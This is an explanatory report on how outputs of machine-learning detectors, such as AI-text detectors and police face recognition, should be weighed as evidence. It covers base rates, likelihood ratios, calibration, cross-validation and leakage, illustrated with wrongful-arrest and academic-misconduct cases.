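# Reasonable doubt and cross-validation when a machine-learning detector's output is used as evidence

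## What is a machine-learning detector, and when is its output evidence?

A machine-learning detector is a computer program that sorts items by whether they belong to a class its user wants to find (the target class). The target class might be essays written by AI, faked recordings, or pairs of photographs that show the same person. Universities run detectors on students' essays, police forces use face recognition to look for suspects, and AI researchers build detectors meant to identify when an AI system is lying. Some of the decisions that follow can lead to a student losing a degree or a suspect going to jail.

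People usually use a detector because they cannot answer the question by looking, so they also cannot see when the detector is wrong. The output seldom helps them find mistakes, because it is a number or a label without an explanation.

### How a detector is made

Nutter's 2019 law-journal article, *Machine Learning Evidence*, describes machine learning as a process in which a computer infers a rule from patterns in a large body of data, so no programmer writes the rule that a detector follows. For an AI-text detector, the data are labelled examples, which are texts known to be written by people or by language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). The computer first turns each text into numbers. A common method is to measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because machine-written text tends to use more predictable words. *AEyeDE* (2026) describes this method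 while proposing a newer one. A formula with adjustable weights then combines the numbers into a single score.

Training sets the weights. The computer scores the examples, compares the scores with the labels, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. It repeats this many times, until the AI texts mostly score high and the human texts mostly score low. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter written for US judges, point out that humans select and define the data for both training and testing. A detector's standard for "human writing" therefore depends on whose writing they include.

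Face recognition works similarly. The training examples are photographs labelled with the person's identity, and the score measures how alike two faces are. Police compare an image of an unknown suspect, the probe image, with a gallery of known faces. Under the policy in NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), New York City officers search a repository of arrest and parole photographs, and the software produces a pool of candidates for a human examiner to review. Such a search can return lookalikes even if the culprit's photograph is not in the gallery.

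A detector's score becomes a flag only once somebody picks a threshold. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) uses a common method for picking one. The researchers ran each detector on 30,925 human-written abstracts that it had not been trained on, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores, so that it flagged 1% of those abstracts. They also tried 5% and 0.5%. The same detector can classify an abstract as AI-written at one of these thresholds and as human-written at another, so a flag depends partly on what share of human-written abstracts somebody decided to allow it to flag wrongly.

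Labels in commercial products often hide that decision. GPTZero, an AI-text detector, labels each text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human", with low, medium or high confidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested it on application essays that predate the release of ChatGPT, which it treated as human-written. Counting "Mixed" as AI use and also accepting lower confidence raised the share of essays wrongly flagged about tenfold.

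### What the number means

A detector's score can mislead if it is read as a probability, even when it is labelled as one. The three detectors in *IdeaLens* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated ideas in long texts, each output a number labelled as the probability that a human wrote the text, so low scores are suspicious. To wrongly flag only 1% of 80,000 human-written documents, the researchers had to set the cutoff at 0.137 for one detector, 0.087 for another and 0.605 for the third. If the third detector's scores were true probabilities, that cutoff would flag some documents with a 60% chance of being written by a human.

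Users sometimes disagree about what a detector's score measures. Turnitin, a company whose software checks student work, reports a percentage. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* describes this as the percentage of the text that the tool predicts to be AI-generated. UW-Superior's *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection* instead says that a higher score means AI is more likely to have generated or manipulated the submission. A student whose essay scores 40% faces a different accusation under each reading. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) raises the same question about a result of "98% AI-generated", which could describe how likely it is that AI wrote the essay or how much of the essay looks machine-made.

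The confusion has consequences outside universities. In December 2023 a patrol officer in Jacksonville, Florida, sent an email that called a face recognition result a match and included the software's line "Similarity: 93%". The candidate was Robert Dillon, a crabber who lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant where a man had tried to lure a child away. A deputy arrested Dillon the following August, and prosecutors dropped all charges in October. Torpey (2026), in *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested*, reports his lawyers' explanation that a 93% score does not mean a 93% probability that Dillon was the suspect. (Much of the detail comes from a proposed complaint, which is one side's account. The city opposes its filing.)

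### Trained intuition

People also reach sound conclusions that they cannot explain. Most of us can recognise a friend across a street without being able to list the features we used. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges* (Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt, 2023) gives the example of human drivers, who rely on intuition, instinct and experience, whereas a driverless car relies on constant calculation.

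As evidence, a detector's output is like trained intuition in that it may be right very often and still come with no reasons that anyone can check. Nutter argues that in many cases nobody can explain how a machine-learning program reached a particular conclusion. Publishing the weights would not help much, because a long list of numbers contains no reasons that an accused student could dispute.

A track record on cases where the truth is known justifies trust in either a detector or a person. A researcher can run one fixed version of a detector on thousands of items and count the errors, which nobody can do with a detective. But Baker and colleagues think that alert drivers generally cope better than AI when circumstances change. A person can also be questioned, although the answer may only restate their confidence. Dillon says he told the investigating officer on the phone that he had a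 scar running from his hairline to his nose, which the officer could have looked for in the footage. The officer replied, "I'm convinced it's you." The scar might not have been visible, since the image that police had searched with was a phone photograph of a screen, with the face partly in shadow.

### Four outcomes and three rates

Measuring a detector's track record requires the ground truth, which is the true class of each test item, established without using the detector. Every item then falls into one of four cells. The numbers below describe an imaginary batch of 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100.

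| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote it | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) |
| A person wrote it | 9 (false positives) | 891 (true negatives) |

The false positive rate is the share of items outside the target class that the detector flags, here 9 of the 900 human essays, or 1%. The detection rate, which technical papers usually call the true positive rate or recall, is the share of items in the target class that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The base rate is the share of all items that belong to the target class, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. It depends on the batch, so changing the detector doesn't affect it.

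Neither error rate means much without the other, since a detector that flagged every essay would catch every AI-written one but also flag every human-written one. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but usually lets more AI-written essays through. Papers such as *AEyeDE* therefore fix the false positive rate, typically at 1%, and compare detectors by how much AI-written text they catch at that rate.

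The most common mistake with these figures is to confuse their denominators. The University of Liverpool's *Guidance for using AI detection tool in Turnitin* cites a false positive rate of 1% and concludes that about 1 in 100 claims of AI use is likely to be false. But the 1% is the share of human-written essays that are flagged, not the share of flags that are false. In the imaginary batch, 9 of the 89 flags are false, about one in ten, and that proportion would change with the base rate.

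### When an output becomes evidence

Nutter follows a law dictionary in defining evidence as something that tends to prove or disprove an alleged fact. A detector's score therefore becomes evidence only when somebody offers it in support of a claim. This report is about claims concerning one person or one item. Researchers who run a detector over several years of admissions essays to learn how common AI writing has become are making a claim about the whole pool, and they can estimate the errors and allow for them. If an admissions officer rejects an applicant because of a flag, the output has become evidence against that applicant, who suffers all the harm if it is wrong.

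An accusation also tends to go beyond what the detector assessed. *Who Wrote This?* separates three tasks: judging whether a text looks more like human or machine writing, working out how it was produced, and vouching that a given student wrote it under the assignment's conditions. An AI-text detector does the first, while a misconduct charge usually concerns the last. Face recognition has a similar limitation. Two photographs may look alike without showing the same man, and even a correct match may establish only that a suspect was in the bank, not that he robbed it.

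### Leads and proof

A detector's output can be used as a lead, which is a reason to look further, or as proof, which is a reason to act against somebody. The same output can be either, depending on what its user does next.

Official guidance mostly permits using a detector's output only as a lead. The US Department of Justice advises police to treat face recognition candidates as investigative leads, never as the sole basis for identification or probable cause. The NYPD requires a visual comparison, a peer review and a supervisor's approval before an examiner reports a possible match, and the report must state that the match alone does not justify an arrest. Detroit has a similar rule. According to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, only one of the nine searches there in 2025 produced a lead. Turnitin, which sells a detector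 for AI-written essays, tells educators in its help page *AI Writing Detection* not to use the result as the sole basis for adverse action against a student.

In practice, police do not always corroborate a facial recognition match before making an arrest. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) recounts how Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after taking few steps to corroborate a false match. A Washington Post investigation found in January 2025 that US police regularly made arrests on a match alone, according to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*.

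The case of Kimberlee Williams shows how a lead can come to be treated as proof without anyone deciding that it should. Her lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) describe the case in a letter to the police of Montgomery County, Maryland. A bank was investigating fraudulent withdrawals made in December 2019, and a face recognition search by an unknown party suggested Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The bank's investigator passed her name to the police. One detective wrote in an email that he was unsure how the bank had identified her and would need a separate verification, but the lawyers found no sign that one was done. Another detective compared photographs of Williams with the bank's images, decided that they matched, and applied for charges, writing only that the bank's investigator had "developed Williams as the suspect". The application did not mention face recognition,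 so the magistrate could not have known that the identification had started as a lead. Williams spent six months in jail before prosecutors in three counties dropped their cases.

### Standards of proof

How much proof is enough depends on the decision. US law has four main standards, here in ascending order.

| Standard | In plain words | A decision that requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The known facts give a reasonable person grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime | A judge signs an arrest warrant |
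| Preponderance of the evidence | The claim is more likely true than false | A civil court orders a driver to pay for an injury |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is highly probable | A court commits someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The evidence leaves no reasonable doubt of guilt | A jury convicts a defendant |

The first standard, probable cause, comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which, as Luckett (2025) quotes it, allows no warrants "but upon probable cause". The standard is low, but a detector's output may not meet it. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for check fraud after a false face recognition match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote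 that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling did not decide the suit.

Universities choose their own standards for misconduct hearings. Many in the United States use preponderance of the evidence, and some require clear and convincing evidence. In any forum, the standard applies to the evidence as a whole, so a detector's flag can help meet it even if the flag alone falls well short. Opening an inquiry normally requires much less evidence, so a weak output can still be a useful lead.

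### Two things called cross-validation

Advice to "cross-validate" a detector's result can mean either of two unrelated things.

In statistics, cross-validation is a way of estimating how well a model performs. A researcher with 10,000 labelled essays might divide them into five parts, train a detector on four and test it on the fifth. The researcher does this five times, training a new detector and holding back a different part each time, and averages the results. Each essay is tested once, by a detector that was not trained on it.

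In ordinary speech, cross-validating a result means checking it against something else. A better word for this is corroboration, which means support for a detector's output from evidence whose errors do not depend on the detector's. In Dillon's case, a licence plate record placing his truck near the restaurant would have corroborated the face match, because a blurred photograph of a face does not affect how a licence plate is read. The police requested such records, which showed no sign of his vehicles in the county on the days around the incident. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer left this out of his warrant application.

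A detector's cross-validation results describe the detector, and they would be the same whichever student it had accused. A university therefore makes an error if it presents excellent results as evidence about a particular student.

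## What does a flag say about the particular case?

A detector's error rates describe how it performs on large batches of items. A misconduct panel wants to know how probable it is that AI wrote one particular essay, given that the detector flagged it. Calculating this from the error rates with Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, also requires knowing how probable the accusation was before anyone ran the detector. No test of the detector can supply that number.

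### From error rates to a probability

The rule is simplest to state in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.

Write A for "AI wrote this essay", H for "a person wrote it" and F for "the detector flagged it". The probability that an essay is both AI-written and flagged equals P(F) × P(A given F). It also equals P(A) × P(F given A). The same holds with H in place of A. If we divide the equation for A by the equation for H, P(F) cancels:

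P(A given F) / P(H given F) = [P(A) / P(H)] × [P(F given A) / P(F given H)]

The odds after the flag (posterior odds) equal the odds before it (prior odds) times the likelihood ratio. For a flag, the likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate.

Washington State University (WSU) cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, the memo announcing this to instructors, reports that the university had used Turnitin to analyse 148,547 assessments in the fall of 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector flags 1% of human-written assessments and 85% of AI-written ones, so that the likelihood ratio is 85. (Turnitin's *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* gives a false positive rate below 1%, while Davis mentions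 studies that found higher rates.)

If AI wrote 20% of the assessments, the prior odds are 0.25 and the posterior odds are 0.25 × 85 = 21.25, which is a probability of 21.25 / 22.25, or 95.5%. Counting gives the same answer. At that base rate, AI wrote 29,709 assessments, and the detector flags 25,253 of them. People wrote the other 118,838, and it flags 1,188 of those. AI therefore wrote 25,253 of the 26,441 flagged assessments, or 95.5%. The next table repeats the count for other base rates with the same detector.

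| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63,132 | 743 | 98.8% |
| 20% | 25,253 | 1,188 | 95.5% |
| 5% | 6,313 | 1,411 | 81.7% |
| 2% | 2,525 | 1,456 | 63.4% |
| 1% | 1,263 | 1,471 | 46.2% |

Davis calculates that a 1% false positive rate would mean almost 1,485 false flags. That is 1% of all 148,547 assessments, so the calculation assumes that every assessment was human-written, in which case every flag would be false. The figure works as an upper limit and is close to the true number if AI use is rare. But a panel can't judge how far to trust one flag from the number of false flags alone, because that also depends on the number of correct flags. If the base rate of AI use falls from 20% to 2%, false flags increase by less than a quarter, while correct flags fall by nine tenths.

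At these settings the false positive rate matters much more than the detection rate. Catching every AI-written essay would raise the ratio only from 85 to 100, while a false positive rate of 2% would halve it. *Who Wrote This?* considers a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. Its ratio is only 19, and at a base rate of 1% only about 16% of its flags are correct.

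The rule also applies to essays the detector does not flag. Their ratio is 15% divided by 99%, or about 0.15. At a 20% base rate, the probability that AI wrote such an essay falls to 3.6%.

### Which base rate?

Nobody knows what share of WSU's assessments AI wrote, and the university's average may not apply to a particular student. Before any flag is considered, a take-home essay in a course where many students use chatbots is more likely to be AI-written than one written under supervision. Anything else the panel knows about the student, such as whether early drafts exist, also affects the odds.

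It is tempting to avoid the problem by leaving the prior out. But a panel that reads a ratio of 85 as "85 to 1 that the student cheated" has in effect set the prior odds at one, which means assuming that half of all students cheat. A better approach is to run the rule backwards and ask what the prior would have to be. With a ratio of 85, a flag is more likely right than wrong whenever the base rate exceeds about 1.2%. A panel may be able to agree that it does, even if it can't agree on a figure. (How high the probability should be before anyone acts is a separate matter.)

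The base rate must also be that of the offence, not of AI use in general. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a proposal for academic publishing, proposes estimating the probability that an author broke the applicable policy, because the same score matters much more where the policy prohibits AI drafting than where it allows it. Suppose AI wrote 20% of the WSU assessments, with permission in three quarters of those cases. If the detector flags permitted and prohibited AI text equally often, 95.5% of its flags correctly identify AI text, but only 24% identify a violation.

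The same proposal includes a template for a detector's report. The report would list the prior assumptions, the evidence used and the evidence missing, and give a result such as "estimated probability of prohibited drafting is 0.38", with a warning if calibration is weak for short texts. This is much more useful than "AI detected", but someone still has to justify the prior assumptions.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

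The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the probability of the evidence if the accused is innocent with the probability that the accused is innocent given the evidence. The University of Liverpool's guidance commits this fallacy by treating a 1% false positive rate as the share of flags that are false. In the running example, where the base rate is 2%, 37% of flags are false.

People who sell detectors make this mistake too. Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, put the detector's false positive rate for single sentences at around 4%. Turnitin has told educators that when the software highlights a sentence, there is a roughly 4% chance that a person wrote it. But if a student wrote the whole essay without AI, that chance is 100% for every highlighted sentence. The two figures would match only if AI had written about half of all the sentences the software examines.

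A percentage on the screen makes the fallacy easier to commit. Turnitin's percentage is a share of the text, and it covers only long-form prose. To treat "100% AI" as evidence, a panel would need to know how often human-written essays get the same result. (The company does add an asterisk to scores from 1 to 20, because its tests found more false positives there.)

The "93%" in Robert Dillon's case has the same gap. His lawyers explain in the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) that a similarity score measures how close two mathematical templates of faces are, and that some systems express it on a scale from zero to 1,000. On that scale the same score might be 930, which nobody would read as a probability. The officer needed to know how often the software gives such a score to two photographs of the same man, and how often to photographs of two different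 men, when one image is as poor as the one he had.

Even a genuine probability depends on a base rate. Suppose a detector reports 98%, and that on a test set with equal numbers of human and AI essays, 98% of the essays with this score were AI-written. The odds that such an essay is AI-written are 49 to 1, and because the prior odds in the test set were 1 to 1, the likelihood ratio is also 49. In a class where AI wrote 2% of the essays, the prior odds are 1 to 49. Multiplying them by 49 gives posterior odds of 1 to 1, so the detector's "98%" should be 50%. *Who Wrote This?* points out that a probability of 100% is justified only if no person could have produced the text.

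### Searching a million faces

Police usually run a face search because they have no suspect, so the prior odds that any particular person in the gallery is the culprit are very low. If the gallery holds a million people and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in every 100,000 comparisons, the search should produce about ten innocent matches. If the culprit is also in the gallery and the software always finds him, there are about eleven matches, each with about a 9% chance of being the right one. Bayes' rule gives the same result, since prior odds of one in a million multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 100,000 give posterior odds of 0.1, or a probability of about 9%. If there is only an even chance that the culprit is in the gallery, each match's chance of being right drops to about 5%.

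An officer could truthfully testify that an innocent man had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching, and a jury would probably take that as near-certainty. I made up the error rate, but galleries of this size and larger exist. FACES, the Florida system that police used in Dillon's case, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the complaint. At the same error rate, one search of FACES would return about 385 false matches.

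A user can reduce false matches by adjusting how many top matches the search returns and how similar a face must be to make the list. NPL (2025), a test report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, describes both settings. But NIST's *Annex 16*, part of the US standards agency's face recognition tests, models investigative searches with a similarity threshold of zero, so the software always returns the most similar faces in the gallery, however poor the resemblance. If the culprit's photograph is not in the gallery, the top candidate is innocent. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) treats detecting whether the culprit is in the gallery as a separate problem. Its method checks where the top candidate's other photographs rank, because several of them should tend to rank near the top if he is the culprit.

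Larger galleries also contain better lookalikes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects witnesses. Participants saw photographs of a "culprit" and later tried to pick him out of a lineup of six. In some lineups, the researchers replaced him with the most similar other man from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images and kept the other five faces the same. The larger the gallery, the more often participants picked the innocent man, and the more confident they were. The study used only eight culprits, all Black men in booking photographs, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Its direction is what one would expect, and gives reason to doubt that a witness who picks the software's candidate has checked the software independently.

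Forensic statisticians have argued for over two decades about whether a database search weakens a DNA match. Pollanen (2025) summarises the dispute in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*. Stockmarr held that searching many profiles makes a coincidental match more likely, while Balding held that the likelihood ratio keeps its value however police found the suspect. Pollanen multiplies the number of people searched by the false match rate to get the expected number of false matches. For DNA, a million profiles and a rate of about one in a trillion give an expected one-millionth of a false match, so the search hardly matters. In the face example the expected number is ten, and Stockmarr's worry is justified. The likelihood ratio is still the same with or without the search, as Balding said, but in the face example it is too small to overcome the prior.

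### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

A flag shows that an essay's score was above the threshold, but not how far above. The ratio of 85 is an average over all scores above the threshold, so it overstates the case against an essay that barely crossed it and understates the case against one with the highest possible score. It would be better to have a ratio for the essay's own score, showing how many times more common that score is among AI-written essays than among human-written ones.

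Logistic calibration is a standard way to estimate this. A researcher collects essays of known origin that played no part in training the detector, half by AI and half by people, and records each score s. The researcher then fits a straight line,

log(likelihood ratio) = a × s + b

and picks the values of a and b that make the known labels as probable as possible. (If the two groups differ in size, the fit also absorbs the prior odds of the sample, and the researcher has to subtract their logarithm.) Suppose the result, in base-10 logarithms, is 5s − 3. A score of 0.6 then gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way. A score of 0.8 gives 10, a score of 1 gives 100, and a score of 0.4 gives one tenth, which favours the student.

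In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) also arrive at a straight-line relationship, but by a different method. They fit one bell curve to the scores of real recordings and another, equally wide, to the scores of fakes, and take the ratio of the curves' heights. They explain that forensic scientists prefer this kind of output because a ratio of 3 means that the evidence supports "fake" over "real" by 3 to 1, whichever detector produced it. The examiner can report that number and leave the prior odds, and the seriousness of each kind of error, to the court.

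### Checking the stated ratios

A stated ratio can be wrong, so it needs to be tested. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal definition of calibration, which specialists shorten to "the LLR of the LLR is the LLR" (LLR stands for log-likelihood ratio). In practice, one collects all the items to which the system gave a ratio of about 10 and checks that this output is ten times as common in the target class as in the other class. If 50 of 1,000 AI-written essays got it, about 5 of 1,000 human-written essays should have got it too.

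The usual summary measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. Each target item (here, an AI-written essay) gets a penalty of log₂(1 + 1/LR), and each non-target item (a human-written essay) gets log₂(1 + LR), where LR is the ratio that the system stated. Cllr is the mean of the two groups' average penalties. A perfect system scores 0 and a system that always states a ratio of 1 scores exactly 1, so users would do better to ignore a system that scores above 1. Confident errors are penalized heavily. For a stated ratio of 100, the penalty is 6.7 if the essay was human-written and 0.01 if it was AI-written.

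That can easily happen when the calibration data are unsuitable. Negroni and colleagues built their detector from five small models, each trained to find one kind of flaw in synthetic speech, and tried calibrating them on four collections of recordings. Only one collection, which combined several kinds of real deepfakes, brought Cllr below 1 (0.638 at best). Calibrating the same models on the artificially distorted speech from training left Cllr at 1 or higher.

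Forensic glass analysis shows how good such ratios can get. In *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, a study from the Netherlands Forensic Institute, Vergeer (2026) used measurements of the chemical elements in glass from 1,053 sources to assess whether pairs of measurements came from the same pane. Vergeer trained a standard statistical model as a neural network to minimise Cllr directly, and repeated the experiment on 21 random splits of the data. The basic version averaged a Cllr of 0.22 on test data and the best version 0.034. The institute's existing system, a conventionally fitted model with a separate calibration step, did better, at 0.022.

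The largest ratios were the least reliable. Even in the run with the best validation score, the most extreme ratios were about ten times too strong. The median run had an excellent Cllr of 0.0225, yet at prior odds of about 1 to 1,000 or lower it did worse than a system that always reports a ratio of 1. Cllr does not capture this because it measures performance at even prior odds, and the prior odds in a database search are far lower. If they are 1 to 1,000 and the system reports a ratio of 10,000 when the correct ratio is 1,000, a 50% probability looks like 91%.

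Examiners therefore often cap the ratio they report at the largest value their test data can support. In a calibrated system, at most one non-target item in a million can get a ratio of a million or more, so checking a ratio that high takes millions of comparisons. Negroni and colleagues note that European forensic guidelines describe ratios above a million as extremely strong support, but few detectors have test data on that scale. Ordinary mistakes also limit the ratio. If one innocent student in 10,000 gets a very high score because somebody uploaded the wrong file, no score can justify a ratio above 10,000, however accurately the software classifies the text.

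### The likelihood ratio wall

Calibration makes a detector's numbers honest, but it does not make the detector better at telling the classes apart. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, published in April, works out what this means for tools that predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offence if released before trial. The central theorem is Bayes' rule rearranged. For a share α of flags to be right when the base rate is π, the likelihood ratio must be at least

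[α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) / π]

which is the posterior odds one wants divided by the prior odds one has.

| Base rate | Ratio needed for half of flags to be right | Ratio needed for 90% to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 81 |
| 5% | 19 | 171 |
| 3% | 32 | 291 |
| 2% | 49 | 441 |
| 1% | 99 | 891 |

A flag from the imaginary WSU detector, with its ratio of 85, would have a 90% chance of being right at a base rate of 10% but not at 5%. Pretrial tools have much lower ratios. Using public data on 4,743 people from Broward County, Florida, Pollanen calculates that COMPAS, a widely studied tool, gave its "high risk" label to 39.6% of those who were later arrested for violence and 9.2% of those who were not, a ratio of 4.3. Other validation studies suggest a range of about 2 to 6. The base rate of violent re-arrest before trial is 2% to 5% in most US jurisdictions. At 3%, about 12% of the flags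 from a tool with a ratio of 4.3 would be right.

Developers often respond to poor results by recalibrating, which means rescaling the scores so that the stated probabilities fit the observed frequencies. Pollanen proves that this cannot help. Recalibration keeps everyone in the same order, so when the threshold moves with the scores, the detector flags the same people. Both error rates stay the same, and so does their ratio.

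A stricter threshold can raise the ratio, so the wall is not a fixed limit. For one common tool, however, Pollanen expects that a strict enough threshold would miss most of the people the tool is supposed to find. A more serious objection is that the base rates come from released defendants, and detained defendants may be more dangerous. Pollanen replies that even doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% would leave the required ratio at about 16. That reply seems right for these tools, although the estimate of 4.3 comes from a single county and uses arrests as a stand-in for violence.

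A detector's user can also change the prior by running the detector only on essays that are already suspicious. An instructor might have doubts about an essay because the student cannot explain the argument or the references do not exist. The base rate among such essays may be 20%, compared with 2% in the whole class, in which case the same flag is right 95.5% of the time instead of 63%. This approach fails if the instructor became suspicious because the prose was smooth and predictable, since the detector may be reacting to the same thing.

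## How are a detector's error rates measured, and what can cross-validation show?

The running example assumes a detection rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 1%. For a real detector, someone has to measure these rates on labelled items, and the results depend heavily on which items they choose.

The worst data for measuring a detector's error rates is the data that trained it. Imagine a program that stores every training essay with its label and gives a new essay the label of the most similar stored essay, a method called nearest neighbour. The program makes no errors on its training data, because the closest match to each essay is the essay itself. It would get the same perfect score if somebody had assigned the labels by tossing a coin, so the score is no evidence that the program can recognise AI writing. Most detectors do not store whole essays, but they have so many adjustable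 weights that they can fit accidental features of the training examples, a problem known as overfitting.

### The held-out test

The basic remedy is to set some labelled items aside before training and test the detector only on those. The lecture slides *Model Evaluation*, from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, recommend choosing these items at random and setting aside at least 500, ideally 10,000 or more.

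The number of texts tested matters because chance has a large effect on small counts. If a detector wrongly flags 5 of 500 human-written texts, the measured false positive rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 2.3%. (If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way should contain the true rate.) With a detection rate of 85%, the likelihood ratio of a flag could then be from about 37 to 260. With 100 false flags among 10,000 human-written texts, the interval for the false positive rate narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

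### Cross-validation in five folds

Texts set aside for testing cannot help to train the detector, which is a serious cost when labelled texts are scarce. Cross-validation avoids that cost by using every text for both purposes. Suppose a researcher shuffles 1,000 texts and deals them into five parts, or folds, each with 100 human and 100 AI texts. In each of the five rounds, the researcher trains a new detector on 800 texts, chooses its threshold using only those 800, and then counts its errors on the fold set aside. The results might look like this:

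| Fold set aside | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| 2 | 3 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| 3 | 0 of 100 | 79 of 100 |
| 4 | 2 of 100 | 86 of 100 |
| 5 | 4 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| All | 10 of 500 (2%) | 420 of 500 (84%) |

The researcher then usually trains a sixth detector on all 1,000 texts and releases that one. The 2% and 84% figures come from the first five detectors, and nobody has tested the sixth.

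### What the average describes

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, asked which detector, if any, such figures describe. For ordinary linear regression, they proved that cross-validation is better at estimating the average error of models trained on many data sets of the same size from the same population than the error of the one model at hand. Their theorem also implies that if a second data set had the same inputs but freshly drawn outcomes, its cross-validation result would be as good a guide to the error of the model trained on the first data set as that data set's own result.

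The proof covers only linear regression, and the gap between the two errors becomes unimportant when there are few inputs and a lot of data. But *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes cross-validation in general the same way, as estimating the error of a modelling strategy rather than of a single fitted model. The paper proposes a method for estimating one model's error by combining that model's own held-out result with results from other random splits. In one of the paper's tests, on bike rental records, this reduced the typical estimation error by about 5%. A university would learn more about its own detector's performance by running that detector on a large batch of new texts.

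The margins of error for cross-validation results are also usually too small. In the example, any two of the five detectors share 600 of their 800 training texts, and every text is used for both training and testing. The five results are therefore not independent, but the usual formula treats them as if they were. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues, with 90 observations and 1,000 input variables, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

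Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, checked the same problem on a collection of 2,047 real data sets. Intervals with a nominal 95% coverage contained the model's performance on a large held-out sample only 55% of the time. The best alternative Roth tried raised this to about 87%. It uses the standard deviation of the five results as it stands, where the usual formula first divides it by the square root of five. For the false positive rate in the table, the usual interval is 0.6% to 3.4% and the wider one 0% to 5.1%. (Roth's data were tables of numbers and the performance measure was a different one, so the coverage for text detectors may differ.)

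Repeating cross-validation with new shuffles has limited benefit. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) derive an exact formula that separates the variation due to which items the researcher happened to collect from the variation due to how the shuffle divided them. Reshuffling the same 1,000 texts a hundred times reduces only the variation due to the shuffle.

### Leakage

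All of this assumes that the test items are new to the detector. If information about them influences training or the choice of model, which practitioners call leakage, the results look better than they should. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers. They also reanalysed studies predicting civil wars, in which complex machine-learning models had seemed far better than older statistical ones. Once they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantively better.

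Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Its entry for law covers a review that found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers. The list cannot be used to estimate how common leakage is across science, because it covers only fields where somebody looked for it. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a commentary on the list, suggests that the total is a vast underestimate.

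**The same person in training and test data.** Suppose a collection contains ten essays by each student, and a random split puts eight of one student's essays in the training data and two in the test data. The detector may classify those two correctly because it has learned the student's style, which won't help it assess a student whose essays weren't in the training data. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey of software that interprets brain recordings, describes how a model can similarly score well by memorising whose brain produced a recording, without learning the signs of disease.

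The remedy is to use grouped folds, which keep all the items from one person together. McCarthy, van Zandwijk and colleagues did this in *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (December 2025), which aimed to infer what a phone's user had been doing from the records on it. Fourteen people carried four iPhones at once while performing 19 activities, including walking, riding a tram and punching a bag. The researchers put all of each person's data in either the training set or the test set, and repeated the procedure with different people held out.

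For each pair of activities, the researchers built a system that outputs a likelihood ratio. Cllr was below 1 for 167 of the 171 pairs, so the ratios were more useful than no information, even for people whose data was not used in training. The system could not usefully tell a train from a tram. The results also give a reason not to rely on accuracy alone. When the researchers replaced their preferred model with a single decision tree (a simple chain of yes-or-no rules), average accuracy fell only from 85% to 83%, but the mean Cllr rose from 0.50 to about 1.3, which is worse than no information.

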